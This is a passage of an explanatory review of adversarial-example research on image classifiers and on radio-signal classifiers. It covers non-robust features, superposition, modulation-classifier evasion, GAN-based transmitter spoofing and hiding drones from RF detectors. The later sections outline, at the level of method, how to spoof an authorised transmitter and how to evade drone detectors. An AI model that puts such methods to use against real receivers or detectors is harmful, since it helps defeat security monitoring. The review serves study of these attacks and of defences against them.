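To test this idea, Ilyas and colleagues checked whether a network could learn from the noise alone:

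1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, the set of small photos with ten classes.
2. For each training photo, they picked a target class and added a small perturbation that made the classifier return it.
3. They stored the altered photo under the target label, so a photo that still looked like a dog might now have the label "cat".
4. They trained a new network only on these altered photos.
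5. They tested the new network on ordinary photos with their correct labels.

Each photo's target class was either chosen at random or set by a fixed rule that gave every photo of one class the same wrong label. The table shows the new networks' accuracy on ordinary test photos. Restricted ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet.

| Training photos | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
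| Ordinary photos with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked photos, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked photos, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing scores 10% on CIFAR-10. The new networks did much better, although nearly all their training labels looked wrong to a person. If the noise that made the first classifier label a dog as a cat had been only a quirk of that classifier, it would not have helped a second network recognise real cats.

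However, noise can also contain faint traces of visible features. Suppose a visible feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can shift it by 0.1. With random targets, the photos labelled "cat" are an even mixture of cats and dogs, so the feature would average 0 without the attack. The attack can raise this average slightly, and a new network could learn from the difference.

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measured this effect with ten simple features that small attacks cannot reverse. A classifier trained on the random-target photos using only these features was right on 23.5% of ordinary photos. Goh compares this with a total accuracy of 88%, but that appears to be the Restricted ImageNet figure. The CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%, so faint visible features could account for more of the result than Goh suggests.

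The fixed-target experiment avoids this problem. If every dog photo is labeled "cat", a network that learns from the visible animals will call ordinary dogs "cat" and nearly always be wrong. Goh's classifier scored 6.8% here, which is worse than guessing. The network trained by Ilyas and colleagues must therefore have learned from something other than the visible animals to reach 43.7%, which makes this result the stronger evidence despite its lower accuracy.

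Hidden patterns would also explain why attacks transfer between networks, since networks that learn from similar data are likely to pick up the same patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five kinds of network on the fixed-target photos. The kinds that learned more from these photos were also fooled more often by attacks made for the original classifier.

### Attacks that teach a network nothing

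Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that an attack can succeed without patterns that other networks can use. Nakkiran trained ten extra networks for the same task as the network f under attack, and looked for a small change that minimises

L(f, x, target) + average of L(fᵢ, x, y)

where L is the loss, y is the true label and fᵢ is one of the extra networks. The first term is small when f returns the target class. The second is small when the extra networks still give the right answer, so the attack avoids evidence that would change their answers as well.

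Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment with each CIFAR-10 class moved to the next label in the list. In the table, "transfer" is how often a newly trained network also predicted the target class. The last two columns show how a network trained on the attacked photos classified ordinary photos.

| Attack | Success | Transfer | Gave the correct label | Gave the next label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
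| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L₂ | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran, L₂ | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new attack almost always fooled the network it targeted but rarely fooled other networks. Networks trained on its images learned to associate the visible objects with the wrong labels, and classified very few ordinary photos correctly.

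A second example shows that an attack can work even when the data contain no hidden patterns to exploit. Each image is almost entirely black or almost entirely white, with small random variations in its pixels, and 10% of the training labels are wrong. A simple rule could tell the two classes apart even if an attacker changed every pixel by 0.9. But after a network had memorised 10,000 training images, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 per pixel flipped its answer for almost any test image. A network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

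*Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019) says the original paper was never meant to attribute all adversarial examples to useful features. The original paper claimed that fixing the faults of individual networks would not be enough, because a network could still learn hidden patterns. The response adds that Nakkiran's attacks did not transfer and that a new network learned nothing from them, which fits the original paper's explanation of transfer.

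The reply seems right about standard attacks, but the PGD results limit the claim. With the L∞ attack, the retrained network classified images by the visible object 40.4% of the time and by the hidden pattern 23.7% of the time. Engstrom and colleagues report that their fixed-target networks favoured the hidden patterns, so which of the two has more influence depends on the attack.

Goh pointed out that the definition of a non-robust feature also covers some features whose useful information is all visible. For example, a feature could be the sum of a visible feature that works well, such as ear shape, and a sensitive term unrelated to the label. The sum is still useful, and an attacker can reverse it, so it counts as useful but non-robust. Engstrom and colleagues accept this criticism of the definition, but answer that the experiment rules out this explanation, because an attack on the sensitive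 term would not teach a new network to classify ordinary photos.

### Are the patterns useful for anything else?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether hidden patterns are useful only to networks that learn from labels. They compared ordinary training, which uses labels, with three methods that learn from images alone. Contrastive learning teaches a network to recognise altered copies of the same photo, masked image modelling to fill in missing parts, and diffusion training to remove noise.

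They used another kind of dataset from the study by Ilyas and colleagues. Each image started as an unrelated picture and was altered until a classifier's last internal layer responded to it as it would to a chosen photo. With an ordinary classifier, the result contained mainly hidden patterns of the chosen photo and still tended to look like the unrelated picture. With an adversarially trained classifier, meaning one that had learned from attacked images with correct labels, the result had visible features of the chosen photo.

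Li and colleagues trained a network on each dataset with each method, added a simple classifier, and divided the classifier's accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached on natural photos. For CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.79 for visible features and 0.31 for hidden patterns. Attacks transferred well between networks of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained with different methods.

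They conclude that hidden patterns are shortcuts tied to one way of training. The hidden patterns did not do poorly simply because they came from a network trained with labels, since the visible features also came from one and still worked with every method. However, the study did not retrain networks on attacked and relabelled photos, so it does not overturn the result of that experiment. A pattern can help an attacker without being useful for other purposes. If most deployed classifiers learn from labels, patterns that work only on such classifiers are enough for an attack.

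The study also weakens the claim by Ilyas and colleagues that ordinary training on the dataset with visible features produces a robust classifier. That claim would suggest that removing hidden patterns from the data removes the vulnerability. Li and colleagues tested one such classifier with a stronger set of attacks, which changed each pixel by up to 4/255, and its accuracy was only 12.4%. Either the method left some hidden patterns in the data or the vulnerability has other causes too.

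### Four classes in two dimensions

Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers called activations. Many researchers think networks represent a feature as a direction in the space of these lists. A layer with two activations has room for only two directions at right angles, which do not affect each other. If the layer has to represent four features, some of their directions can't be at right angles, so those features can affect each other. Representing more features than a layer has activations is called superposition, and the unwanted effect of one feature on another is called interference.

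Suppose an input consists of four numbers, each giving the evidence for one class, and the true label is the class with the most evidence. A network must store all four in a layer with only two dimensions. It gives class one the direction (1, 0), class two (0, 1), class three (−1, 0) and class four (0, −1). Neighbouring directions are at right angles, but classes one and three have opposite directions, as do classes two and four. Evidence for class three therefore cancels evidence for class one. The network scores each class by how far the stored point lies in that class's direction.

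| Evidence for classes one to four | Stored point | Score for class one | Score for class two | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.5, 0, 0 | (0.6, 0.5) | 0.6 | 0.5 | one |
| 0.6, 0.5, 0.15, 0 | (0.45, 0.5) | 0.45 | 0.5 | two |
| 0.574, 0.526, 0.026, −0.026 | (0.548, 0.552) | 0.548 | 0.552 | two |

In the second row, the attacker has added a little evidence for class three. This lowers the score for class one from 0.6 to 0.45, so class two now has the highest score even though its evidence has not changed. The true label is still class one, which has four times as much evidence as class three.

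The network works well as long as classes one and three rarely appear together. With four dimensions, it could give every class its own direction, and each class's score would equal the evidence for that class. An attacker could then make the network choose class two only by giving that class the most evidence, which would change the true label.

The third row shows a more efficient attack, from *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026). Let Wₑ be the matrix that turns the input into the stored point, and let wⱼ and wₖ be the directions that the network uses to score classes j and k. For a given L₂ distance, the change that most favours k over j is

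δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(wₖ − wⱼ)

To move from class one to class two, the attacker lowers the evidence for classes one and four and raises the evidence for classes two and three, all by the same amount. A change of 0.026 to each is enough, which gives an L₂ size of 0.052. An attacker who added evidence only for class three would need a change of more than 0.1.

### Testing the formula

Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks on this kind of task and compared the changes predicted by the formula with those PGD produced. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two changes point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The average was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions scored about 0.

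The formula is the gradient of the gap between two scores, and PGD also follows a gradient. Because these networks are linear, the two would match closely whether or not interference made the attack possible.

Experiments that varied the amount of superposition provide better evidence. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. Adding classes without adding dimensions made the networks steadily less robust. When the team forced one class to stay at right angles to all the others, attacks between the remaining classes did not change that class's inputs.

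Interference could also explain why some attacks transfer and others do not. Two networks may store the same features in different arrangements, so evidence that lowers a score in one may raise it in the other. Stevinson and colleagues tested this with seven classes in two dimensions, and varied which kinds of evidence tended to appear together:

| Evidence in the training data | Arrangement in different networks | Transfer |
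|---|---|---|
| Independent | Varied widely | 5% |
| Linked in pairs | Partly the same | 33% |
| Linked in a circle, so neighbouring classes often appear together | Nearly identical | 98% |

The most effective attack depends only on the angles between the directions, so it is the same for two networks if one's directions are a rotated or mirrored copy of the other's.

### Does interference explain attacks on images?

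Stevinson and colleagues trained transformers to classify photographs, with a narrow layer just before the final scores. They used the angles between classes in that layer to predict how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target. For example, one attack that changed a classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship".

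On CIFAR-10, the correlation between the predicted and measured effects was 0.89 with two dimensions in the narrow layer, 0.59 with five and 0.16 with ten. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it fell from 0.61 with 20 dimensions to 0.34 with 100. The team also trained networks without a narrow layer but with stronger weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's parameters small. The strongest weight decay reduced the number of dimensions the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

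These results show that when a network has few dimensions, the arrangement of classes affects how an attack on one class changes the scores of the others. They are weaker evidence that interference causes the vulnerability. With only two dimensions, raising one class's score almost inevitably changes the others in a predictable way. The network with two dimensions also classified only 58.7% of clean photos correctly, compared with 89.3% for the one with ten. Attacks still succeeded against the network with ten dimensions, even though its final layer had room for every class and the correlation was close to zero. Stevinson and colleagues describe superposition as sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

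In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They build on a 2022 study by Nelson Elhage and colleagues, who first proposed the link. In Gorton and Lewis's small networks, 100 features had to pass through 20 dimensions. When each feature appeared less often, the networks stored more features in superposition and generally became easier to attack. However, vulnerability dropped when the features were arranged in opposite pairs, as in the four-class example. Adversarial training also reduced superposition, so in these networks superposition and vulnerability each affected the other.

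Gorton and Lewis tested whether making a real image classifier, ResNet18, more robust through adversarial training also reduces superposition. They could not test the reverse, by changing the amount of superposition and measuring robustness, because nobody knows which features such a network stores. They compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions using a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the first one's activations from a few features at a time. The autoencoder made smaller errors on the more robust networks, which the researchers took as a sign of less superposition. But adversarial training may simplify activations in other ways that also make them easier to rebuild.

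PGD images also activated 2.8 times as many autoencoder features as clean images did in the last part of the network. An attack that works through interference should cause an increase, because it has to push many features at once. But an autoencoder might also need more features to reconstruct any activations that differ from its training data.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition. They measured each autoencoder feature's share pᵢ of the total activation, and computed the effective number of features as

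F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

If four features have equal shares, F is 4. If one feature has 97% and the other three have 1% each, F is about 1.2. The amount of superposition is F divided by the number of neurons in the layer.

Adversarial training increased F by up to a factor of two on two-class tasks, but reduced it by as much as 60% on some ten-class tasks. Wider networks tended to gain features and narrow ones to lose them. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, early layers lost up to half of their effective features while the deepest layers gained up to four times as many. These networks became more robust, so it cannot be a general rule that less superposition means more robustness. This may not contradict Gorton and Lewis's ResNet-18 result, which came from ImageNet, a much harder task on which a network of that size might have to give up features. Neither study settles the question, because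 both depend on how well an autoencoder identifies features.

### Where the explanations agree and differ

One attack can combine visible cues, hidden patterns and interference. To make a classifier label a photo of a dog as a plane, PGD might make the photo slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. It might also add a fine texture common in photos of planes, and activate unrelated features that lower the score for "dog". NatADiff, the attack that mixes features of two classes in a generated picture, relies more on visible cues.

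The explanations differ on whether the data or the network makes a feature fragile. Ilyas and colleagues argue that a hidden pattern is fragile because a small change to the input can reverse it. Stevinson and colleagues argue that the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on its angle to the other features. If they are right, giving a network more room to represent features could help without any change to the data. The network would still learn hidden patterns, because they would still improve its accuracy. More room also would not remove a bird feeder from the training photos, although randomising the backgrounds might.

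High transfer is compatible with all three explanations, because networks can share a visible cue, a hidden pattern or an arrangement of features. The four networks that mistook feeders for hummingbirds, for example, had learned the same visible cue. Low transfer is more informative. In the test with independent evidence, only 5% of attacks transferred, even though every network used the same evidence for the same task. Differently arranged features can explain why the other attacks failed to transfer, which shared patterns cannot. Nakkiran's attacks might also rely on interference from such arrangements, once the search has removed everything that other networks respond to.

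Gorton and Lewis argue that the relabelling experiment does not rule out interference, even though evidence for class three should not teach a network to recognise class two. In their view, an attack activates a mixture of features that are useful in themselves. The four-class example supports their argument when targets are random. Averaged over the three possible starting classes, the best attack towards class two raises the evidence for class two, lowers it for class four and leaves it unchanged for classes one and three. A new network could learn roughly the right rule from these attacks.

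With fixed targets, every class-one input in the example is labeled "two", and its evidence for class one is much larger than any change the attacker made. The new network would instead learn that class-one evidence means "two", and would misclassify ordinary inputs. Hidden patterns therefore explain the 43.7% accuracy in the real fixed-target experiment more easily than this simple form of interference does, though a real network stores far more features than the example's four.

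### Does the attacked input stay within the distribution?

An attack that uses visible cues can stay within the data distribution. A dog in the sea is unusual, but anyone could take that photo, and a photo of a bee on a bird feeder needs no editing. Xiao and colleagues' pasted images are less natural because the cut-out objects may have odd edges or lighting. A real photo of the same scene would pass most tests for belonging to the distribution, except those that require a common combination of object and background.

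With hidden patterns, each part of the input may be normal while the combination is not. In the brightness example, a typical attacked cat photo has an average brightness of 0.497, which is ordinary for a dog photo but about 2.8 standard deviations below the mean for cats. A detector that checked only the brightness or only the animal's shape would not flag it. This fits measurements by Stutz and colleagues, in which ordinary adversarial noise moved images almost at right angles to the manifold, even if the noise contained patterns that occur in natural images.

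Stevinson and colleagues expect attacks based on interference to leave the manifold in general, because they activate features in combinations that natural inputs do not produce. Their synthetic data include exceptions. When the evidence values are independent, each one is either zero or a random number between 0 and 1, so the attacked input (0.6, 0.5, 0.15, 0) could be an ordinary sample that the network gets wrong because the network has too few dimensions. The more efficient attack in the third row contains a negative value, so it could not be a sample from this data. If classes one and three never appeared together in the data, the first attack would also be outside the distribution.

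## What counts as adversarial when the input is a radio signal?

Most of the definitions so far rely on people to judge what an input shows. That doesn't work well for a radio signal, which people cannot see or hear directly. But the signal's label describes how a transmitter produced it, and researchers can test whether an altered signal still carries its message by decoding it.

### How a radio signal gets its label

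A transmitter encodes bits in a radio wave by changing the wave's strength, frequency or phase (its position within a cycle). The rule that maps bits to these changes is called the modulation. BPSK, one of the simplest, uses two phases, one for 0 and one for 1. QPSK uses four, so each phase carries two bits.

A receiver records the wave as pairs of numbers called I and Q. I measures how strongly the wave matches a reference wave, and Q does the same for a copy of the reference shifted by a quarter of a cycle. Each pair is a point in a plane, where the distance from the centre gives the wave's strength and the angle gives its phase. BPSK uses two points on opposite sides of the centre, PAM4 uses four points along a line, and QAM16 and QAM64 use square grids of 16 and 64 points. Each point the transmitter sends is called a symbol. Noise scatters the received points around the intended ones,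 so closely packed grids are easier to misread.

Modulation classification means identifying a signal's modulation from a short run of I/Q pairs. Regulators use it to monitor the airwaves, and eavesdroppers need it before they can decode a message. A standard dataset contains 220,000 simulated signals covering 11 modulations. Each signal has 128 pairs, or 256 numbers.

The true label here is the modulation that the transmitter used or, for the spoofing and drone attacks below, who or what sent the signal. This makes the error-region definition easier to apply, since it requires the classifier to be wrong about the altered input. If a BPSK receiver can still decode an altered BPSK signal, the signal still works as BPSK, and a classifier that labels it QAM16 is wrong. Flowers, Buehrer and Headley (2019), in *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications*,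 therefore replace human perception with the bit error rate, the share of bits that the intended receiver gets wrong.

### Where the perturbation enters

Flowers and colleagues imagine a transmitter that wants to reach a friendly receiver while hiding its modulation from an eavesdropper. They describe three settings:

- **Direct access:** the attacker changes the numbers just before they enter the eavesdropper's classifier. This requires control of the eavesdropper's equipment, and the friendly receiver is unaffected.
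- **Self-protect:** the transmitter adds the perturbation to its own signal. Both the eavesdropper and the friendly receiver pick it up, along with noise.
- **Cover:** a separate device broadcasts the perturbation, which combines with the signal at the eavesdropper. The device cannot easily synchronise its broadcast with the signal.

*Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (Kim, 2020) studies attacks from a separate transmitter. Such an attacker has to account for the channel, which is how the wave weakens and shifts on its way to the receiver. One version of the attack needs only the channel's statistical distribution, not its exact state.

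### Measuring an attack by its power

A fixed limit on the change to each number makes little sense for radio, because signals vary greatly in strength. Researchers instead compare the power of the signal with that of the perturbation, in decibels (dB):

ratio = 10 · log₁₀(signal power / perturbation power)

At 10 dB, the perturbation has a tenth of the signal's power, and at 20 dB it has a hundredth, so a higher ratio means a weaker attack.

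Flowers and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, which changes every I and Q value by ε. This adds 2ε² to the energy of each pair, or 16ε² to each symbol, since their signals had eight pairs per symbol. They scaled the signals to an energy of 1 per symbol, so the step for a given ratio is

ε = √(10^(−ratio/10) / 16)

At 10 dB, ε is about 0.079. The panda image needed a change of only 0.007 per value, but Flowers and colleagues point out that it had at least 196,608 values to change, compared with 256 in the radio signal.

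With direct access, an attack at 10 dB pushed the classifier's accuracy below the roughly 9% expected from random guessing. Random noise needed 8 dB more power, or about six times as much, to have the same effect. Longer inputs made the classifier more accurate on clean signals but also gave the attacker more values to change. Among networks that read 128, 256 or 512 pairs, the one with the longest input was the most accurate without an attack and the least accurate under attack when the ratio fell below 15 dB.

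### What it costs to hide the modulation

In the self-protect setting, the perturbation also interferes with the friendly receiver, so the transmitter must send a stronger signal to keep the bit error rate the same. For a BPSK signal received at 10 dB above the noise, a perturbation at a ratio of 8 dB required about 2 dB of extra transmission power, an increase of 58%. An eavesdropper with clear reception then almost always misidentified the modulation, but one who received the signal at 10 dB above the noise still identified it correctly 20% of the time. To reduce eavesdroppers' accuracy to about zero more generally, the transmitter needed a ratio of 4 dB and about 4 dB of extra power.

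Other modulations were harder to protect. For QPSK, getting the eavesdropper's accuracy below 20% required 4 dB. For QAM16, a perturbation at 4 dB corrupted about 16% of the bits even without noise, so in many cases the attack would impair the friendly receiver more than the eavesdropper.

Small changes on the way to the eavesdropper also weakened the attack. In one BPSK example, adding noise with half the perturbation's power restored the correct answer on average, though this did not work with every modulation. At a ratio of 12 dB, starting the eavesdropper's recording four samples late raised its accuracy by 20%. An attack that works on a stored signal may therefore fail when the signal is transmitted.

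### A small change or a readable message?

Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, stay closer to the original idea of an imperceptible change. They call a perturbation nearly imperceptible if it is no stronger than the noise already in the signal. For each wrong label, their attack searches for the smallest step that changes the classifier's answer, then uses the smallest of these steps. With perturbations about as strong as the noise, the classifier got every signal wrong at all three noise levels they show.

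But a perturbation as strong as the noise may be easy to notice. It doubles the unwanted energy, while the energy of random noise across 256 values typically varies by only about 9% from one signal to the next. A receiver that knew the usual noise level and could subtract the intended signal would easily detect the increase. A perturbation with a tenth of the noise's power adds only about 10%, which could pass as ordinary variation. The attack still lowered accuracy considerably at that strength, so adversarial examples also exist under this stricter limit.

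Sadeghi and Larsson also made a single perturbation that works on many signals. They collected the gradient directions for a sample of signals, found the direction that captured most of their variation, and scaled it to the desired power. At 10 dB, the perturbation halved the classifier's accuracy. A version made on a substitute network and shifted randomly in time worked nearly as well, so a separate device could use it without knowing the signal or synchronising with it.

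Hameed, György and Gündüz (2019), in *The Best Defense Is a Good Offense*, limit the change so that the intended receiver can still decode the signal, not so that it looks like the original. In their basic attack, the change had about 7% of the signal's energy, a signal-to-change ratio of 11.5 dB. The table shows how often an eavesdropper with very clear reception identified each modulation. GFSK and CPFSK carry bits in the wave's frequency, and 8PSK uses eight phases.

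| Modulation | Unaltered signal | Altered signal |
|---|---|---|
| GFSK | 100% | 2% |
| 8PSK | 98.6% | 1.7% |
| QPSK | 99.6% | 7% |
| PAM4 | 100% | 9.6% |
| BPSK | 100% | 76% |
| CPFSK | 100% | 96.3% |
| QAM16 | 48% | 37.6% |
| QAM64 | 52.6% | 37.6% |

The effect on the message also varied with the modulation. In one test of ratios from about 21 dB down to 5.5 dB, the receiver decoded BPSK, QPSK, GFSK and CPFSK without errors, with the help of an error-correcting code. QAM64 had many errors because its points are so close together. A limit on the perturbation's power alone therefore does not guarantee that the receiver can still decode the message.

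To protect the message, Hameed and colleagues removed the part of each attack step that would increase bit errors:

g′ = g − (g · e)e

Here g is the gradient that raises the classifier's loss, and e is a vector of length 1 in the direction that raises the bit error rate fastest. With good reception, the modified attack hid the modulation about as well as the unmodified one and caused fewer bit errors, though QAM64 still had far more than without an attack. DelVecchio, Flowers and Headley (2020), in *Effects of Forward Error Correction on Communications Aware Evasion Attacks*, trained a network to produce the altered signal directly, using a loss that combines evasion, bit errors and perturbation power. The network balanced evasion and communication better when the message had an error-correcting code, even without explicit information about the code.

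### When has a signal become another modulation?

If an attacker changes a QAM16 signal enough, "QAM64" may become a reasonable answer. Radio researchers can measure this more precisely than image researchers can. When they know the statistics of the noise, they can in principle calculate how likely each modulation is to produce the received signal. No classifier can do better on average than one that picks the most likely modulation.

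*SafeAMC* (Maroto, Bovet and Frossard, 2021) uses this ideal classifier as a reference. Under ordinary random noise, the best way to make a signal resemble a target modulation is to move each symbol towards the nearest point that the target uses. If an attack on a neural network does the same, the network is probably relying on the right features.

*On the benefits of robust models in modulation recognition* (2021) examined an ordinary network that was always right on simulated signals with little noise. An attack at 20 dB lowered its accuracy to 4.8% without moving the symbols towards the nearest points of other modulations. The paper concluded that the network had learned accidental patterns in the training data. Classifiers with hand-designed features were vulnerable too. On four modulations, an attack of the same strength cut the accuracy of one such classifier from 97.7% to 25%, and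 that of a neural network from 100% to 48.5%.

When Maroto and colleagues trained networks on attacked signals, new attacks did move the symbols towards real points of the target modulation. On a harder dataset, with 24 modulations and many very noisy signals, this training raised one network's accuracy under a 20 dB attack from 5.1% to 25.1%. It also lowered the network's accuracy on unattacked signals from 45.2% to 37.2%.

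Attacks often made classifiers confuse related modulations, such as BPSK with PAM4 or QAM16 with QAM64. This does not prove that the attacked signal has acquired real features of the other modulation. A simplified calculation that ignores noise and considers only the symbols shows why.

Suppose every modulation has an average power of 1. BPSK then has points at 1 and −1, while PAM4 has points at about ±0.45 and ±1.34. To turn BPSK into PAM4, an attacker has to move half the symbols inwards and half outwards, which takes a perturbation with 21% of the signal's power. Moving them halfway takes about 5%. An attack 20 dB below the signal has only 1% of its power, so the altered signal is still much closer to BPSK, and a classifier that labels it PAM4 is wrong.

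Moving every QAM16 symbol halfway to the nearest QAM64 point takes only about 1% of the signal's power, so a 20 dB attack can make the signal fit both modulations almost equally well. This supports Maroto and colleagues' suspicion that their perturbations had been strong enough to change the true class. They had found that a network could no longer tell QAM16 from QAM64 after adversarial training.

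A low bit error rate shows that the message survived, but it doesn't establish which modulation label is correct, because the signal may have become a typical example of another modulation. For example, the QAM64 grid has four points around each QAM16 point. A transmitter could move every QAM16 symbol onto one of these points, and a QAM16 receiver would still decode every bit if there were no noise. The label "QAM64" is then wrong if the true label is the modulation the transmitter started with, but it can be right if the true label is the modulation most likely to produce the signal, as in the definition by Stutz and colleagues.

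### Imitating an authorised transmitter

An attacker can also try to match the distribution of genuine signals without starting from one of them. *Generative Adversarial Network for Wireless Signal Spoofing* (Shi, Davaslioglu and Sagduyu, 2019) simulates an attack on a receiver that uses a classifier to decide whether a signal came from an authorised transmitter. Each transmitter's hardware shifts the signal's phase slightly, and the path to the receiver changes its phase and strength. The classifier looks for the combined effect in 400 measurements taken over four symbols.

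The attacker uses a transmitter and a helper, which is a second receiver placed close to the real one. Together they train a generative adversarial network over the air:

1. The attacker's transmitter sends generated signals, with a flag that tells the helper they are fake.
2. The helper trains a discriminator to tell these signals from the authorised transmitter's.
3. The helper sends its verdicts back, using one bit for each.
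4. The attacker's transmitter adjusts its generator to make the discriminator fail more often.

After training, the attacker sends generated signals to the real receiver without the flag. The table compares this attack with two simpler ones.

| Attack | Share of fake signals accepted |
|---|---|
| Random signals | 7.9% |
| Recorded and replayed genuine signals | 36.2% |
| Generated signals | 76.2% |

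Replay works poorly because the recorded signal has passed through the attacker's hardware and travelled along two paths instead of one. The generator can learn to compensate for these effects. In the longer study, *Generative Adversarial Network in the Air* (2020), success rose to 98.6% when the attacker trained closer to the authorised transmitter. When the attacker moved a tenth farther away after training, success fell from 76.2% to 65.2%.

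The generated signals did not match the genuine distribution exactly. The receiver accepted 92.7% of genuine signals, so it would have accepted about the same share of perfect imitations. Instead, the attack succeeded 76.2% of the time in one case and 98.6% in the other. In the second case, the generator seems to have found signals that the classifier accepts more readily than real ones. As with mimicry attacks on intrusion detectors, the attack only has to succeed on the properties that the detector measures.

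The receiver's classifier was also trained on signals from other transmitters, not on generated ones, so the 76.2% does not measure how well a classifier trained on the imitations would do.

### What if the imitation were perfect?

The greatest possible advantage of any classifier depends on the total variation distance, d. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the genuine and generated distributions give to any set of signals. If half the signals are fake, the best possible accuracy is

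(1 + d) / 2

In the main experiment, the receiver accepted 92.7% of genuine signals and 76.2% of fake ones. The difference of 16.5 percentage points implies that d was at least about 0.165. On an even mixture of genuine and fake signals, the receiver would be right about 58% of the time. A better classifier might have done much better, so d could be much larger.

If the imitation were exact, d would be 0 and the best possible accuracy would be 50%. Any classifier that sees only the waveform would accept fake signals as often as genuine ones, so rejecting more fakes would mean rejecting more genuine signals too. More training data or a larger network would not help, because the waveform would contain no information that distinguishes the two.

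The receiver would need other information, such as a cryptographic code that only the authorised sender can produce, or a measurement from another location. Extra antennas can provide some of it. When Shi and colleagues gave the real receiver and the attacker's helper four antennas each instead of one, the attack's success rate fell from 76.2% to 62%.

A perfect imitation is also a problem for the error-region definition, which requires one true label for each input, because the same waveform could have come from either sender. If the label is whoever sent the signal, an accepted fake is an error, but no classifier could reliably avoid it from the waveform alone. If the label is the more likely sender, it depends on how often each one transmits. For example, if the authorised transmitter sends nine out of ten signals, "authorised" is the right label for every waveform, and none of the fakes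 count as adversarial examples.

*Intelligent Disruption* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies distribution matching to a different target, a neural network that decodes messages. Its generator makes perturbations meant to leave the received signals looking like clean ones. Even a perfect match would not protect the message. If two messages were equally common and an attacker could turn each one's signal into a perfect signal for the other, the distribution of received signals would stay the same, but the decoder would get every message wrong.

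### Hiding a drone from a detector

In *Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors*, Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues (2025) used real transmissions to test the cover setting, which Flowers and colleagues had left for later work. They attacked systems that recognise drones by their radio signals. These systems turn the signals into a spectrogram, a picture of which frequencies are active at each moment, and run an object detector on it.

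The team optimised the I/Q values of a short waveform that a separate transmitter could repeat continuously. They did not alter the spectrogram directly because turning an altered spectrogram back into a radio wave is difficult. Random time shifts during training made synchronisation unnecessary. The loss rewarded hiding one type of drone and penalised changes in how the detector scored the others.

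At 10 dB, the waveform worked against five detectors at distances of 3, 5 and 7 metres. Without the attack, the detectors missed at most 9.6% of the target drone's signals. With it, three detectors missed at least 99.5% at every distance. A fourth missed 71.5% at 3 metres and all of them at 5 and 7 metres, and the fifth missed between 87.5% and 90.7%. The detectors missed at most 18.3% of the other drones' signals. In digital tests, random noise of the same power had almost no effect, so the waveform was not simply drowning out the drone's signal.

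The target drone was still transmitting, so failing to detect it was a real error. But the team ran the experiments in an office with idle drones and did not report whether the perturbation disrupted the drone's own radio link. The attack also worked less consistently in digital tests with other drones. For one model, two of the five detectors still had detection scores of 0.90 and 0.92.

### Filters and the manifold of clean signals

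A receiver usually filters out frequencies outside the band that carries the signal. This removes part of an ordinary adversarial perturbation, because the perturbation's energy is spread over all frequencies. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-Domain Constraints*, tested four standard attacks at 20 dB on a classifier for 26 modulations. Without a filter, the attacks succeeded 91.9% to 97.7% of the time. A filter that passed a 135 kHz band reduced this to 41.1–45.3%.

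The researchers then applied the filter to the gradient before each attack step, which kept the perturbation mostly within the signal's band. They also restricted the perturbation to the moments that most influenced the classifier. This attack succeeded 92.8% of the time without the filter as a defence and 90.2% of the time with it. Matching the frequencies of genuine signals was enough to get past this defence, but the altered signals may still be atypical in other ways.

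Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples*, propose a more general filter. They treat adversarial examples as departures from the manifold of clean signals, and train a network to bring them back. During training, the network sees mixtures

xₜ = t · x + (1 − t) · noise

and learns to recover the clean signal x. To defend a classifier, the researchers feed each incoming signal to this network with t set to 0.85, as if it were 15% noise, and classify the result.

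The defended classifier correctly classified 70% of unattacked signals drawn from 24 modulations. As PGD attacks grew stronger, its accuracy fell from 42.3% to 37.1%, but remained at least a fifth higher than with adversarial training. The advantage was larger against types of attack not used in that training. Under the strongest version of one such attack, DeepFool, accuracy was 60.1%, compared with 30.2% for adversarial training.

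Two problems weaken these results as evidence for the manifold explanation. First, an exact projection onto the manifold would leave a clean signal unchanged, but this network also removes useful detail. Accuracy on unattacked signals was 80.4% with t at 0.9 and only 37.7% with t at 0.7. Second, the "clean" signals contained noise with a tenth of the signal's power, so they did not lie on a thin surface.

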